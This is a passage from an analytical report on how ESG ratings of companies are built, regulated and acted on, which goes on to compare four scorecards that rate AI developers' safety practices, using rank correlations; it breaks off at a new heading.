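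The review shows that a company could raise its MSCI rating without cutting emissions, and that this was normal among large American companies. To prove that MSCI ignored cuts when companies did make them, the journalists would have needed to check how many of all the companies that cut emissions were upgraded. Many of the 155 companies were also in industries such as banking and software, where direct emissions have little weight in the rating. MSCI's written explanations cover the main reasons for an upgrade, so a small gain on carbon performance could have raised a score without being mentioned.

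In May 2022, S&P Dow Jones Indices announced that it had removed the electric carmaker Tesla from the S&P 500 ESG Index, while the oil company ExxonMobil stayed in. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, called ESG "a scam". S&P explained that Tesla's score had hardly changed but that other carmakers had improved, leaving Tesla in the bottom quarter of its industry group worldwide. The index excludes companies in that quarter. S&P cited Tesla's lack of a published low-carbon strategy, weaknesses in its codes of conduct, claims of racial discrimination and poor working conditions at its factory in Fremont, California, and its handling of a federal investigation into deaths and injuries linked to its Autopilot driver-assistance system.

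Musk's complaint is partly justified. S&P marked Tesla down for lacking a carbon strategy document even though its whole business is to replace petrol cars, a clear example of a practice indicator diverging from impact. ExxonMobil could stay in the index because S&P compared it with other energy companies, not with Tesla. Musk also complained that S&P had rated Exxon among the ten best companies in the world, but that list ranked companies by their weight in the index, which depends on market value.

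S&P may still have scored Tesla correctly, because the rating covers labour and safety as well as climate, and a maker of clean cars can treat its workers badly. Anyone who thinks Tesla belonged in the index has to say how much avoided petrol should count against racial discrimination, and there is no agreed answer. The case also does not show how often such surprising results occur, since critics picked Tesla because the outcome looked absurd, and nobody publicises the many companies whose ratings look reasonable. It is most useful for tracing how the method works, and it shows that a company can lose its place in the index without doing anything worse than the year before.

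### What the EU and UK rules require

The European Union's regulation on ESG rating activities, 2024/3005, has applied since July 2026. *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products* (Pfaff and Utermarck, 2026), a paper for the International Capital Market Association, sets out its main duties. Raters based in the EU need authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises them, and foreign raters need one of several forms of approval. Raters must publish their methods, data sources and assumptions, disclose the weights they give to environmental, social and governance matters, and say whether a rating concerns financial materiality, impact materiality or both.

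The United Kingdom is about two years behind. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, published its final rules for ESG raters on 3 November 2026 (Professional Adviser, *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time*, 2026). Raters can apply for authorisation from 24 June 2027 and will need it from 29 June 2028 (FCA, *PS26/22*). Later in November, the FCA set out the fees raters will pay (BusinessGreen, *FCA sets out regulatory fees for ESG ratings providers*, 2026). Its proposals covered governance, conflicts of interest and complaints, and gave rated companies a chance to correct factual errors before and after a rating comes out, according to the law firm Foot Anstey's *FCA consultation for the regulation of ESG ratings*.

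These rules work best at reducing misunderstanding and secrecy. A saver who reads the label should be able to tell a rating of financial risk from a rating of impact, and an investor can find out whether a rater scores missing data as zero. The right to correct errors should remove some plain mistakes. However, companies with large reporting departments can use it most easily, and they have little reason to point out errors in their favour.

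Disclosing methods does less to address the problem of rewritten scores. Refinitiv publicly announced its 2020 change, including the new treatment of blanks, but researchers still needed an old copy of the database to see how the change had affected the link between scores and returns. Regulation also only partly addresses conflicts of interest. The EU bars ESG raters from carrying out statutory audits, for example, but the bias that Li and colleagues found arose between separate businesses with the same parent company.

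None of the EU duties that Pfaff and Utermarck describe requires a rater to test its scores against later emissions, accidents or fines. They note that the regulation deliberately leaves the choice of method to raters. Raters are expected to use rigorous methods that they can justify, but they can justify a method by argument without checking its results. The FCA says it wants ratings to be "transparent, reliable and comparable", but it also mentions no test against outcomes in its summary of the final rules.

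The EU is stricter with credit raters. Its 2009 regulation requires them to validate their methods against historical experience, including by back-testing (checking how well past ratings predicted what happened). Regulators could not copy this rule directly for ESG raters, because no single event shows whether an overall ESG rating was right. They could apply it to parts of a rating, for instance by requiring a rater that scores carbon management to publish how its past scores compared with later emissions.

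### How much investors rely on the ratings

Some investors would say regulators are worrying about the wrong thing, because professionals don't take ESG ratings at face value. Pfaff and Utermarck surveyed asset owners and managers with about $28 trillion between them. Almost all produced their own ESG scores, and on average they used about six outside providers. An investor who compares six sources and then forms its own view is less exposed to one rater's mistakes.

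CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Methodological Changes in ESG Ratings Influence Investors* (2025) reports that institutional investors barely adjusted their holdings after MSCI changed its method in 2010. Careful investors should react this way, since a new formula doesn't change the company. The FCA's case for regulation also suggests some scepticism among investors. The FCA estimated that problems in the ratings market cost £495 million a year, and Pension Policy International's *UK. FCA unveils ESG ratings proposals; consultation launched* reports that much of this came from extra checks by asset managers.

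The objection is weaker for people without research departments. Individual investors did respond to MSCI's new scores in 2010. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner also cite research showing that money flows strongly towards funds with good sustainability ratings.

Professionals are not fully independent of the raters either. They build their internal scores mostly from data and ratings they buy, so they can inherit a rater's gaps and estimates. Most of the investors in Pfaff and Utermarck's survey also used outside ratings to comply with their clients' mandates. If a mandate requires a minimum MSCI rating, a manager has to follow the mandate even if they think a company's rating is wrong.

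EU law may soon increase this kind of reliance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new categories for sustainable funds, including one called "ESG Basics". A fund could qualify by showing that its ESG rating was better than the average for the investments it chooses from, so even managers who don't trust the ratings would have a reason to buy them.

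## What companies do once they are rated

If more funds have to buy highly rated companies, as the European Commission's proposal would encourage, companies have more to gain from a high rating. They can earn one by polluting less or by publishing more. Finding out which they do requires data on the same companies before and after a rating arrived or changed, because comparing scores with emissions at a single moment can't show it. The few studies with such data have mixed results. Some American companies appear to have cut toxic emissions after KLD first rated them in the early 2000s. Later changes in MSCI's ratings moved investors' money but had almost no visible effect on companies' behavior.

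### Rewarding what the rater can see

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when only some are easy to measure. In one of their examples, a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will get more work on whatever the tests cover. But teachers have limited hours, so they will spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A flat salary can therefore serve pupils better than a strong reward for test results.

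A rated company has a similar choice if investors reward its score. Let *x* be the effort it adds to real emissions cuts and *y* the effort it adds to reporting, both compared with before it was rated. A negative value means it does less than before.

Cost of the added effort = (*x*² + *y*²)/2 + *kxy*

Gain in score = *ax* + *by*

Here *a* and *b* are the points a company earns for each unit of real effort and reporting effort, respectively, and *k* is how much each kind of work interferes with the other. *k* is positive if the same five engineers have to fix the leaks and fill in the questionnaires, and zero if separate teams with separate budgets do the work.

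Suppose a point of score is worth one unit of cost to the company. It will add each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when *a* = *x* + *ky* and *b* = *y* + *kx*. Solving the two equations gives:

*x* = (*a* − *kb*) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

*y* = (*b* − *ka*) ÷ (1 − *k*²)

With *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.7 and *k* = 0.5, real effort falls slightly, since (0.3 − 0.35) ÷ 0.75 is about −0.07, while reporting effort rises by (0.7 − 0.15) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.73. The company does less to cut its emissions than before the rating existed, even though the rater gives points for real cuts.

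| | *a* | *b* | *k* | Real effort | Reporting effort | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score favours reporting | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.07 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Score favours real cuts | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.73 | −0.07 | 0.49 |
| Separate teams | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Reporting helps real cuts | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1.13 | 1.05 |

Swapping *a* and *b* reverses the result, but the score rises by 0.49 either way, so an investor who sees only the score can't tell the two companies apart. When the tasks don't compete (*k* = 0), both kinds of effort rise. In general, real effort rises only if *a* is greater than *kb*. If *a* is less than *kb*, real effort falls further when investors care more about the score. If they care twice as much, the fall doubles from 0.07 to 0.13.

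The last row is the hopeful case. A company that has to publish its emissions must first measure them, and whoever measures them may find a leaking valve. Nobody has measured *k* for real companies, and it probably differs between them. The model is therefore useful for working out what to look for, but not for predicting how much a rating will change.

### Policies that fail in two ways

The model assumes that effort on real cuts reduces emissions. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish two ways a policy can fail. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. In means–ends decoupling, it carries the policy out faithfully, but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose.

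A cement maker that announces monthly energy audits but never holds them shows policy–practice decoupling. If it holds the audits, trains its staff and files the reports, but its kilns burn as much coal as before, that is means–ends decoupling. An inspector could detect the first problem by asking for the audit reports, but would have to check the fuel bills to detect the second.

Bromley and Powell argue that means–ends decoupling, in which organisations carry out policies that do little to achieve their goals, has become more common as outsiders demand more evidence that organisations do what they promise. If so, when raters check more carefully whether companies carry out their policies, companies will partly replace empty promises with diligent but useless work. That work can be worse than an empty promise in one respect, because it uses money and staff time.

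The two kinds of decoupling are hard to tell apart in the data. KLD's ratings of environmental strengths did not reliably predict later pollution, and either kind could produce that result.

### Toxic emissions after a first rating

The most encouraging evidence comes from KLD's expansion. In 2001 KLD began to cover all of the Russell 1000, an index of the largest American companies, and in 2003 it added the 2,000 next largest. It chose companies by index membership, which depends on market value, rather than by how clean they were or whether they had asked for a rating.

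In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) used the expansion to study several hundred companies. Those with a poor first rating later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with better ratings or none. Chatterji and Toffel had predicted that poorly rated companies would respond most where improvement was cheap or they stood to gain more from it.

Some emissions cuts are very cheap. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) lists examples that companies reported to the EPA. An electrical equipment maker lowered its copper emissions by reducing its margin of error in cutting wire from 10% to 7%. A chemicals company had shift supervisors walk around every four hours looking for leaks.

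Sharkey and Bromley asked whether a company also responds when KLD rates its competitors. They followed 252 companies from 2000 to 2004, identified each one's competitors by comparing product descriptions in annual filings, and compared each company's emissions over time as KLD rated more of those competitors. The table shows the direction in which emissions changed as the share of rated competitors rose.

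| The company's own rating | More competitive industry | Less competitive industry | Heavily regulated industry | Lightly regulated industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Fell | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |
| Good, mixed or neutral | Fell | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| None | No clear change | No clear change | Fell | No clear change |

The top row matters most to anyone hoping ratings can replace regulation. Poorly rated companies responded to having more rated competitors only where customers could easily switch or regulators were already watching. In heavily regulated industries, even companies without a rating cut their emissions, perhaps because they expected KLD to rate them next.

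These effects are too large to be believable. On average, each extra percentage point in the share of competitors that were rated was associated with 6.6% lower emissions, so a rise from 20% to 40% would imply a cut of about 74%. The likely cause is that the study measures emissions as the logarithm of pounds released plus one. On that scale, a company that goes from 100 pounds to zero improves about as much as one that goes from a million pounds to 10,000. A few small emitters that stopped could produce a huge average effect while hardly changing how much pollution reached the air and water.

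The direction of the effect is more credible, though other explanations remain. A company may earn a poor rating after an unusually bad year, and its emissions would then tend to fall anyway. This can't fully explain the drop, because in Sharkey and Bromley's data companies with neutral or good ratings cut their emissions at least as much as those with poor ones. That result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a bad rating shames companies into action. Because KLD expanded in only two steps, the researchers could adjust for a steady trend over time but not for events in particular years, such as the 2001 recession, although they did adjust for each company's sales and number of employees, which should remove part of the recession's effect.

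Companies report their own toxic releases, so some may have lied. If they lied when they thought they could get away with it, the reported cuts should be smaller in states where inspectors visit more often. Sharkey and Bromley checked and found that they were not smaller. The test is weak because it uses 2009 inspection rates for the state where a company has its headquarters, and its factories may be in other states.

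### Investors respond to MSCI's letters

Companies have more reason to respond to a rating if investors use it, as American ESG funds do with MSCI's. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2023) compared five major ratings and found that only MSCI's helped explain which shares these funds held when all five were analysed together.

They then followed 3,665 American companies through 4,679 changes of MSCI letter rating between 2013 and 2020, comparing them with companies whose ratings had not changed at the time. ESG funds owned 17.1% more of a company two years after an upgrade than just before it, and 13.1% less two years after a downgrade. Ownership had shown no trend in the year before the changes, which makes it more likely that the ratings caused the shift.

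The rise in ESG fund ownership after an upgrade is tiny in dollar terms. ESG funds owned 0.064% of the average company before its upgrade. For a company worth $10 billion, that is $6.4 million, and a 17.1% rise brings it to about $7.5 million. An increase of that size is unlikely to persuade a chief executive to rebuild a factory.

Share prices moved more than fund ownership did. Downgraded companies' shares returned less than expected, and the gap peaked at 3.8% after 19 months. ESG funds sold less than a hundredth of 1% of a company's shares, which seems too little to have caused this. Other investors may also follow MSCI without calling themselves ESG funds, or some downgrades may have coincided with bad news. The researchers showed that the effect on fund ownership held after allowing for prominent scandals, but they didn't show the same for share prices.

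The funds took up to two years to buy and sell, and did not respond significantly more to large changes in the underlying score or in the company's practices. Berg, Heeb and Kölbel conclude that managers use the ratings mainly to comply with their funds' rules. A company that narrowly moves from BBB to A by adopting a new policy can therefore expect about the same reward from these funds as one that gets there by overhauling its operations.

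The companies themselves hardly reacted. In the two years after an upgrade or a downgrade, neither their capital spending nor MSCI's scores for how they managed environmental and social issues changed measurably. Those scores count policies and programmes as well as results, so the companies did not respond even with visible changes to their policies or programmes.

Governance was the exception. Companies improved their governance practices after a downgrade and let them slip after an upgrade. The researchers suggest that governance reform is cheaper and less controversial than environmental or social reform. The same pattern could also appear if some of the rating changes came from errors in MSCI's governance scores that later disappeared.

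Other researchers have found larger responses to more specific information. In a study of companies in many countries, Gantchev, Giannetti and Li (2022) found that firms improved their environmental and social practices after negative news coverage. Managers, customers and regulators can learn what went wrong from a news story about a spill, but a fall in a company's MSCI rating from A to BBB can come from its own conduct, its competitors' improvement or a change in MSCI's weights.

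### Upgrades nobody earned

Investors might buy upgraded companies because they noticed the same improvements as the rater. Choi, Ferri and Macciocchi ruled out this explanation by looking at companies whose scores rose only because the rater began to cover more companies.

Refinitiv scores a company on each indicator by comparing it with others in its industry:

Score = (companies that do worse + half of those that do equally well, counting the company itself) ÷ all companies with data

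Suppose a manufacturer is one of ten companies with data and does better than four of them, with no ties. Its score is 4.5 ÷ 10, or 45%. Refinitiv then adds ten smaller companies, and the manufacturer does better than eight of them. Although nothing at the manufacturer has changed, its score rises to 12.5 ÷ 20, or 62.5%, which moves it from Refinitiv's "satisfactory" band to its "good" band.

This happened on a large scale from 2015, when Refinitiv started to extend its American coverage from about 1,000 companies to about 3,000. *Do Investors Fixate on ESG Ratings?*, a 2023 draft by Choi and colleagues, reports that the Refinitiv ratings of companies already covered rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points. The same companies' ratings from Sustainalytics and KLD did not jump.

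ESG funds became more likely than other funds to hold companies whose scores had risen, but they did not buy more of the companies they already owned. The draft attributed the effect mostly to funds that follow an index. The published version, *Do Mutual Funds Respond to Mechanical Changes in ESG Ratings?* (2026), finds it among actively managed ESG funds too, especially small funds, funds with many holdings and funds with low fees, which have the least money to spend on checking each company.

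Choi and colleagues also looked for changes in the companies' toxic releases, greenhouse gas emissions, legal violations and boards, and found none. This establishes that some investors buy shares because of the score itself. These investors were no more likely to press the upgraded companies for reform through shareholder votes, so they don't seem to have bought the shares to improve the companies. The finding doesn't prove that companies ignore ratings, because a company whose score rises without any effort on its part has no particular reason to improve.

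### Dearer capital can make polluters dirtier

Ratings could change how companies behave by affecting their cost of capital. If investors avoid poorly rated companies, those companies have to offer higher returns to raise money, which should give them a reason to reform. Hartzmark and Shue (2022), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that this pressure may instead make their conduct worse.

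One study found that cheaper financing led to small improvements in emissions at best among low-emitting companies, while more expensive financing made high-emitting companies considerably dirtier. For example, a power company short of cash may put off replacing an old boiler.

Differences in starting emissions make this asymmetry worse. Suppose an insurer emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per $1 million of revenue and a cement maker emits 1,500. If cheap capital leads the insurer to halve its emissions, it saves 1 tonne per $1 million of revenue. If expensive capital raises the cement maker's emissions by 2%, it adds 30 tonnes. Hartzmark and Shue argue that sustainable investors routinely make the mistake of rewarding large percentage cuts at companies that had little to cut.

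Their result applies only indirectly to ESG ratings. Much of the variation in financing costs they studied came from how well companies were doing financially, and a company in financial trouble has reasons to cut corners that a healthy company with a poor ESG rating doesn't. The pressure from ESG investors may also be too weak to matter in either direction. Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) argue that its effect on the cost of capital is negligible, although Brière and Ramelli (2021) found that companies seen as green invested more when demand for green shares was unusually high.

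Punishing all heavy emitters doesn't reward the ones that improve. If a fund refuses to own any cement maker, for example, no cement maker can win it back by cutting emissions. A rating that compares cement makers with each other gives each one a reason to outdo its rivals, but the rater's scoring method determines whether a company does so by cutting emissions or by writing policies.

### Improvements that arrive within a month

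Raters sometimes change how much each criterion counts, which shows how companies respond. In the multitask model, giving more points for something companies can change on paper raises *b*, so companies should put more effort into reporting.

*ESG Ratings Management* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2024) found that when a leading rater put more weight on certain criteria, companies' reported performance on them improved in the same month. The effect was stronger among companies whose shareholders and customers cared about ESG. The paper found no sign that the improvements predicted real changes in behaviour.

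A company can publish a policy in a month but can rarely rebuild a production line that fast, so a quick rise in its score suggests that most of the improvement was in reporting. Some of that reporting may be honest. A company may have had a sound safety programme for years and only now have a reason to mention it. Its new score is then more accurate than the old one, but the rating has not made anyone safer.

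Companies can profit from such adjustments if investors don't check what the score is based on. Bams and van der Kroft (2023) report causal evidence that demand from socially responsible investors lowers the cost of capital for companies that inflate their ratings.

Investment funds are rated too, and some seem to manage their ratings in much the same way. In *Do Sustainability Ratings Induce ESG Window-Dressing by Mutual Funds?*, Chen, Chen and You compared funds' actual returns with the returns that their published quarter-end holdings would have earned. After Morningstar began to rate funds on sustainability, the published holdings looked greener than the actual returns suggested. A fund could produce this gap by selling shares in an oil company in the last week of March and buying them back in April. Funds trade for many other reasons, but the gap grew most among funds near a rating threshold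 and those with an ESG label, which had the most to gain from looking green on the reporting date.

Disagreement between raters may encourage this behaviour. *Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* (Rudkin, 2026) models funds that can either make changes that two raters both reward or tailor their holdings to one rater. In the basic version, effort on shared improvements is proportional to √((1 + *s*)/2) and effort aimed at a single rater to √((1 − *s*)/2), where *s* is the similarity of the two methods, from −1 to 1. When similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.5, shared effort falls by about 9% and single-rater effort rises by 58%. Companies that answer to several raters have a similar choice. Even shared effort helps the world only if what both raters reward does some good, and the model does not establish whether it does.

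Unstable rating methods also weaken companies' incentive to improve. *Do Firms Care about ESG Ratings?* (2024) reports that one change in Refinitiv's method lowered scores by an average of 7.8 points out of 100 and moved some by as much as 25. A manager who has seen this happen may doubt that a year's work on emissions will show up in the score.

### When a rating changes conduct

The KLD and MSCI results conflict less than they seem to. Sharkey and Bromley measured pounds of chemicals emitted, while Berg, Heeb and Kölbel looked at capital spending and MSCI's own management scores. A factory could reduce its emissions by tightening its valves without changing either of the other two measures. The companies in the KLD studies were also being rated by KLD for the first time, which would have surprised them more than a downgrade from BBB to BB by MSCI.

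But KLD and MSCI also rewarded different things. The surest way for a company to lose KLD's concern for substantial emissions was to release less. In the model's terms, *a* was high compared with *b*. Companies could improve their MSCI scores more through policies alone. The available remedies also differed, since a company can fix leaks within months, but replacing a cement kiln takes far longer than writing a carbon policy.

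A rating is most likely to improve a company's conduct when the score depends on a measured outcome, the company can improve that outcome quickly and cheaply, and regulators or customers will act on a bad result. If a company can raise its score by producing a document, and investors check only the letter grade, the rating will mostly improve the company's reporting.

If a rater stopped giving points for reporting, *b* would fall to zero. In the first example, with *a* still at 0.3 and *k* at 0.5, real effort would rise from −0.07 to 0.40, but reporting effort would fall to −0.20. A rater that relies on companies' own figures would then have less information for scoring their emissions. KLD could avoid this problem with toxic releases because federal law already required factories to report them.

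## How far scorecards of AI developers agree

Raters of AI developers have few compulsory records like the toxic release reports that KLD could use, so they work mostly from what the companies choose to publish. Three current scorecards, and a fourth that its author has stopped updating, rank the leading developers in a similar order. But the scorecards cover few of the same companies, and some use the same evidence, so their agreement is a weaker sign of reliability than it looks.

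### Who runs the scorecards and how they score

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) comes out twice a year. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. FLI staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports, test results and their own survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they know about.

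The Index has no fixed weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters. FLI averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain grades with equal weight. If reviewers weight all indicators in a domain equally, each of the four on safety frameworks counts for about 4% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing counts for less than 2%.

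On FLI's scorecard, where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33. The letter grades are less dependable than the numbers, since OpenAI's 2.28 is a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text of the same report.

SaferAI rates only safety frameworks. Its researchers scored those of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). A criterion gets 0% if the framework doesn't mention it, 50% if the framework covers it moderately well and 100% if the coverage is exemplary. Vague wording such as "may consider" lowers the score. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

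These scores measure almost only practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn points for defining a danger threshold even if it set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

Stanford's index measures transparency. Its December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth a point each. The indicators cover how a company builds its model, the model itself and how people use it. They include whether the company discloses how much water it used in training and whether it has published a whistleblower policy. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

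The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made several others stricter. Some companies did become more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it stopped doing so in 2025.

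Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch (2025) alone. He scored seven companies in seven weighted categories, with a strong emphasis on extreme risks. He said the scores and weights were largely judgment calls, writing, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

### Who pays, and other interests

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, but anyone can read these four scorecards for free. FLI and SaferAI are nonprofits, and university researchers run most of Stanford's index. Unlike Refinitiv, none of them has subscribers who want scores that predict stock returns.

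Some raters also have ties to the companies they score. SaferAI helped write the safety framework of the AI company G42 and then ranked it third out of 12, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI disclosed this in its paper, and the rank may be deserved, since advice from risk specialists should improve a framework. But SaferAI was partly scoring its own work. Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on Stanford's index, took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores. A colleague reviewed his contributions.

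FLI's interests are more political than commercial. One of its reviewers heads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. One indicator covers a company's stance on safety laws, and another covers whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be controlled. A company that disagrees with FLI about policy can therefore lose marks even if its models are no more dangerous than its competitors'.

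### The same five companies on four scorecards

Only five companies appear on all four scorecards.

| | Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI's paper | Stanford, 2025 | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st (2.66) | 1st (34%) | 1st | 1st (27%) |
| OpenAI | 2nd (2.28) | 2nd (33%) | 3rd | 3rd (17%) |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd (2.01) | 4th (20%) | 2nd | 2nd (21%) |
| Meta | 4th (1.32) | 3rd (21%) | 4th | 4th (5%) |
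| xAI | 5th (0.65) | 5th (16%) | 5th | 5th (3%) |

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how well two such orders match, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones. With *n* companies and no ties:

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The Index and SaferAI differ by one place on both Google DeepMind and Meta. The squared differences add up to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24) = 0.90.

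The Index also has a correlation of 0.90 with both Stanford's index and AI Lab Watch, which rank the five companies identically. SaferAI has a correlation of 0.70 with each of those two. The average for the six pairs is 0.85.

All four scorecards put Anthropic first and xAI last among the five companies. If two raters agreed on those two places and ordered the other three companies at random, their correlation would still average 0.80. The scorecards' average correlation therefore provides little evidence that raters can reliably order OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

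### Eight companies on two scorecards

Eight companies appear in both the Index and Stanford's index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, gives DeepSeek a score of 32, Alibaba 26 and xAI 14. The other companies' ranks below follow the order in which Wan and colleagues list them.

| | Index | Stanford | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
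| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 18) ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.79.

DeepSeek accounts for half of the total. It earns points for transparency because it released its model's weights and published a fair amount about how it built the model, but it has no safety framework. Without DeepSeek, the correlation would be 0.93.

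The two scorecards again agree mainly about the top companies. The correlation between them is 0.80 among the Index's top four companies and exactly zero among its bottom four (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). They rank DeepSeek and xAI in opposite order.

### What such small samples can show

If SaferAI had ranked the five companies at random, its ranking would have matched the Index at least this closely about 4% of the time (in five of 120 possible orders). For the eight companies, the chance is between 1% and 2%. The scorecards are therefore probably related, but that is a very low standard for a measuring instrument.

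The size of the correlation is much less certain. The eight companies aren't a random sample of AI developers, because raters deliberately choose the most prominent ones. Even if they were, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.96, and at the bottom of that range the two scorecards would barely agree.

A single new edition of a scorecard can also change how closely it agrees with another. In the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), xAI scored slightly higher than Meta (1.17 against 1.10), and the Index's correlation with the scores in SaferAI's paper was 0.70. Seven months later, Meta had overtaken xAI, and the correlation with the same paper's scores was 0.90.

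The evidence does not show that AI raters agree more than ESG raters, whose average correlation was 0.54. That figure is based on the scores of 924 companies, so it reflects the gaps between scores as well as the companies' order, while a rank correlation reflects only the order. A rank correlation treats SaferAI's one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI the same as its 12-point gap between OpenAI and Meta, because each is a difference of one place. The choice of statistic hardly matters for the five companies rated by both the Index and SaferAI, since the correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.87.

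The mix of companies matters more. The Index includes Anthropic, which has published several versions of a detailed safety framework, and Mistral, which has published none, so any two raters who look for frameworks will rank Anthropic above Mistral. ESG raters would also agree more often if they compared only a few companies with very different records. The correlation between SaferAI's and Stanford's scores falls from 0.70 to 0.54 when Amazon, the only other company they both rate, is added to the first five. The match with the ESG figure is a coincidence, but adding one company can be enough to turn apparently strong agreement into moderate agreement.

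Rank correlations also hide disagreement about how good the companies are. FLI and SaferAI both rank Anthropic first, but FLI's reviewers gave its safety framework a B−, while SaferAI gave it 34% of the available points. A reader would probably think the framework was decent after seeing only the B−, but poor after seeing only the 34%.

### Why Meta and Google DeepMind change places

SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind four times Meta's score. The three sources of disagreement between ESG raters (scope, measurement and weight) can help explain this difference.

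AI Lab Watch's gap is easy to split up, because each category contributes its weight multiplied by the difference between the two companies' scores.

| AI Lab Watch category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
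| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
| Total | 100% | 21% | 5% | 16.4 |

Safety research is the clearest difference in scope. It contributes 3.9 of the 16.4 points, but SaferAI excludes it because its researchers read only the frameworks, partly to avoid giving an advantage to companies that publish a lot.

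Risk assessment accounts for almost half of the gap, mainly because the two raters measure it differently. Both consider whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, but AI Lab Watch looked for tests companies had carried out, while SaferAI looks for commitments in the framework. Meta's framework does well on commitments. Stelling and colleagues credit it with concrete scenarios of how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and with detailed plans for monitoring models after release. They found that Google DeepMind's framework relied more on wording that leaves the company discretion.

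As with the ESG raters, how one classifies a disagreement depends on how finely one divides the topics. Someone who treats promising to run tests and running them as separate topics would call this a difference in scope.

Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta in all seven of AI Lab Watch's categories, so no set of weights would have put Meta first. In SaferAI's ratings, a small change in weights would reverse the order. Meta leads by 1 point on identifying risks, 6 on analysing them and 3 on governance, but trails by 7 on treating them. With equal weights, Meta's lead is (1 + 6 + 3 − 7) ÷ 4 = 0.75 points. If risk treatment counted for a third of the score instead of a quarter, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be slightly ahead.

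Meta's lead is also small enough to fall within ordinary scoring differences. Moving the score on one of the 65 criteria from 25% to 50% changes the overall score by about 0.4 points if the criterion has average weight, so two such changes would erase the lead. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable evaluators could disagree about steps like these.

Scores on SaferAI's criteria have already moved by more than that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet for an earlier edition of the Index, gave Meta 33% for identifying risks, while SaferAI's later paper gave it 23%, which lowers Meta's overall score by 2.5 points. A companion sheet, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), gave xAI 23% for governance, and the paper gave it 16%. SaferAI re-scored companies that updated their frameworks and rechecked the others for consistency, so the changes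 could reflect new documents, new judgments or both.

Stelling and colleagues say that their ratings and AI Lab Watch's complement each other because they measure different things. Kumar and colleagues defend ESG raters in the same way, but the defence is more convincing here because SaferAI says plainly that it rates documents. A regulator can use SaferAI's score to see what Meta has committed to, but would have learned more from AI Lab Watch about what Meta had tested by mid-2025. Whether or not one accepts this defence, the one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is too small to mean much.

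### Shared evidence

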